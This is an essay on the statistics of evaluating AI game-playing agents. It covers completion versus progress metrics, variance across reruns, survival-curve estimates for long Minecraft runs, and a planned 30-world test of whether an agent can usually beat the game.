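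GameWorld reports both the share of tasks that an agent completes and its average progress. The best agent completed 21.2% of the tasks but made 41.9% progress, so a reader who saw only the progress figure might greatly overestimate how often it succeeds. Progress is also based on the highest level an agent reaches during a run. If the agent dies with actions left, the game restarts and the agent keeps its highest progress so far. An agent that once collects six of the ten coins it needs gets 60%, even if it never gets past two again.

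Over ten reruns, the completion rate had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.4 points. The best agent led the second by 0.6 points, or one task, which is weak evidence that it is better. The reruns all used the same 170 tasks, so their spread does not measure how much scores would change with other tasks. For an agent that completes 13% of tasks, choosing a different 170 would add a standard error of about 2.5 points if the tasks were independent. The true figure is probably larger, because each game supplies five tasks and results within a game are likely to be correlated.

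GameWorld normally pauses while the agent thinks. When Ouyang and colleagues let the games continue, two models completed slightly more tasks. The limit was still 100 actions, but each action now came with several extra seconds of play. The researchers warn against comparing the two sets of scores. Evaluators have to specify whether a limit is measured in actions, game time or real time.

In SpeedrunBench, a run is a list of the buttons pressed in each frame. Since the games are deterministic, anyone can replay the list to confirm the run and its finishing time. But a list that wins on every replay may still come from an agent that rarely finds one. To measure how often it does, researchers have to rerun the agent from scratch.

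The number of frames remains informative as long as agents can get faster. The interquartile mean is a useful summary of several runs for a score like this, which has no fixed maximum. With only one run per agent, part of the difference between two agents' times may be luck.

### Games that take a day

A large company can afford to repeat a long game 30 times, although cost is the main objection to this kind of test. Faldor and colleagues estimate that their Minecraft win cost about $520, so 30 such runs would cost about $15,600, which is less than the $18,817 that GPT-6 Astra's best ARC-AGI-3 result cost. The company can do the runs at the same time, so the test need not take more than a few days.

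The real bill could be higher, because the $520 was at an introductory price and the standard price is twice as much. Failed runs may also cost more than wins, since they continue until the time limit. A hobbyist probably could not afford 30 runs, but cheaper methods exist, each with its own bias.

The server saved the Gemini team's world every five minutes, so researchers could start many runs just before the dragon fight and concentrate testing on the part that took the longest. However, the saves would come only from teams that got that far, perhaps with unusually good equipment. Suppose half of all teams arrive well equipped and win 90% of their fights, while the others win 30%. The win rate across all teams is 60%, but testing only saves from well-equipped teams would give 90%. Runs from the same save also share its starting conditions, so they count as one cluster.

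An agent may also rely too much on a solution it is given at the start. In SpeedrunBench, models that started with a slow winning run of a platform game shortened it by at most 12%. Five of them finished the level about four to five times faster when they started from scratch.

Milestones can show how far the agent got in a failed run and how long each step took. Faldor and colleagues recorded times for 13 steps, so 30 runs would produce far more information than 30 wins or losses. But early milestones can be a poor guide to the end of a game, as Claude's long stalls in Pokémon showed. Researchers should therefore report milestones separately and not count 12 of the 13 steps as 92% of a win.

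A survival curve shows the estimated share of runs still unfinished after each hour. It can include runs that stopped early for an unrelated reason, such as a power cut, because they still show that the agent had not won by then.

Suppose researchers plan ten runs of 48 hours. One wins after 20 hours, a power cut ends two others after 24, and three more win after 27, 30 and 41. The remaining four reach the limit without winning. After the first win, 90% of runs are still without a win. Seven runs are still going at hour 27, so the second win reduces the estimated share without a win to 90% × 6/7 = 77%. The next two wins reduce it to 64% and then 51%, so the estimated chance of winning within 48 hours is 49%.

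The average time of the four wins, 29.5 hours, would be misleading because it leaves out the runs that took longer or never finished. The curve can also mislead, because it assumes that runs that stopped early would have done about as well as the others. If a developer stops runs that are going badly, the estimate will be too high, so those runs should count as failures.

Shorter time limits save money but may end a run before the event that decides its result. Cheng and colleagues prove that if this event can come at the end, unfinished runs may give no information about the final result. The Gemini team did not open the portal to the dragon's region until 13 hours and 17 minutes into the run, so a 12-hour limit would have ended it before the fight.

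### A plan for the claim "this agent can finish Minecraft"

The first step is to decide what "can finish" means. One win is enough to show that finishing is possible, but most readers will probably take the claim to mean that the agent usually succeeds. This plan therefore tests whether the agent wins in more than half of new worlds.

| Decision | Plan |
|---|---|
| Agent | Four Gemini 4 Argon players with the same instructions and version of Mineflayer throughout, and empty memories at the start of each run |
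| Population | Worlds generated by Minecraft Java Edition 1.20.4 with default settings, on Easy |
| Sample | 30 seeds from a public random draw, made after the team freezes the agent |
| Repeats | A second run in ten of those worlds, chosen at random before the first launch |
| Limit | 48 hours, not counting time when the server is down |
| Success | The server log records the dragon's death before the limit |
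| Crashes | The run continues from the latest save; if no save works, a reserve seed replaces the world and the report lists both |
| Main result | Wins in the 30 first runs |
| Other results | Times for the 13 steps, deaths, cost, and agreement between first and second runs |

Emptying the memories matters because the Gemini agents keep notes, and lessons from one run could help in the next. Testing a claim about learning from experience would need a different design. The team can first use practice worlds to fix bugs, as long as it lists those runs and leaves them out of the main result. Nobody may help the players during a counted run.

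Each first run takes place in a different random world, so an exact binomial calculation gives these limits:

| Wins in 30 worlds | One-sided 95% lower limit for the success rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 50% |
| 24 | 64% |
| 27 | 76% |
| 29 | 85% |
| 30 | 90% |

The team needs at least 20 wins to support the claim. An agent with a true success rate of 80% would reach 20 wins 97% of the time, but an agent with a true rate of 70% would reach 20 only 73% of the time. If the team expects a rate near 70%, it should plan more runs. Fifteen wins would not show that the agent usually fails, because the two-sided interval for its success rate would be 31% to 69%.

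Thirty runs are usually too few to support a claim of 90% reliability. Even an agent that wins 95% of the time would win all 30 only about one time in five. To have an 80% chance of showing that such an agent's win rate exceeds 90%, the team would need nearly 200 worlds.

If 20 of the first runs win at the reported cost and the other ten continue to the limit at the same hourly rate, the first runs will cost about $19,600 and the ten repeats will add about $6,500. The repeats are too few to measure the agent's reliability in any particular world, but if the first and second runs in the same world often end differently, luck within a world clearly affects the outcome.

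Thirty runs on Easy don't test performance on Normal difficulty, so other settings need their own samples. If the agents won 24 of those runs, the team could accurately write, "The agents killed the dragon within 48 hours in 24 of 30 new worlds on Easy."
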